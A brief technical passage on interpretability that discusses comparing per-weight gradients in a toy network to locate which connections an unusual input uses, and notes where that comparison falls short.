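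The gradients behind the correlation score might also help to locate the mechanism. In the toy network, comparing them weight by weight shows that the unusual input, unlike normal inputs, uses a1→b2 and b2→y but not a2→b1. Keenan and colleagues combine all the weights into one number and did not try such a comparison. The comparison would still miss part of the explanation, because the gradient for a2→b2 is zero for all three inputs, although this connection normally keeps b2 inactive.
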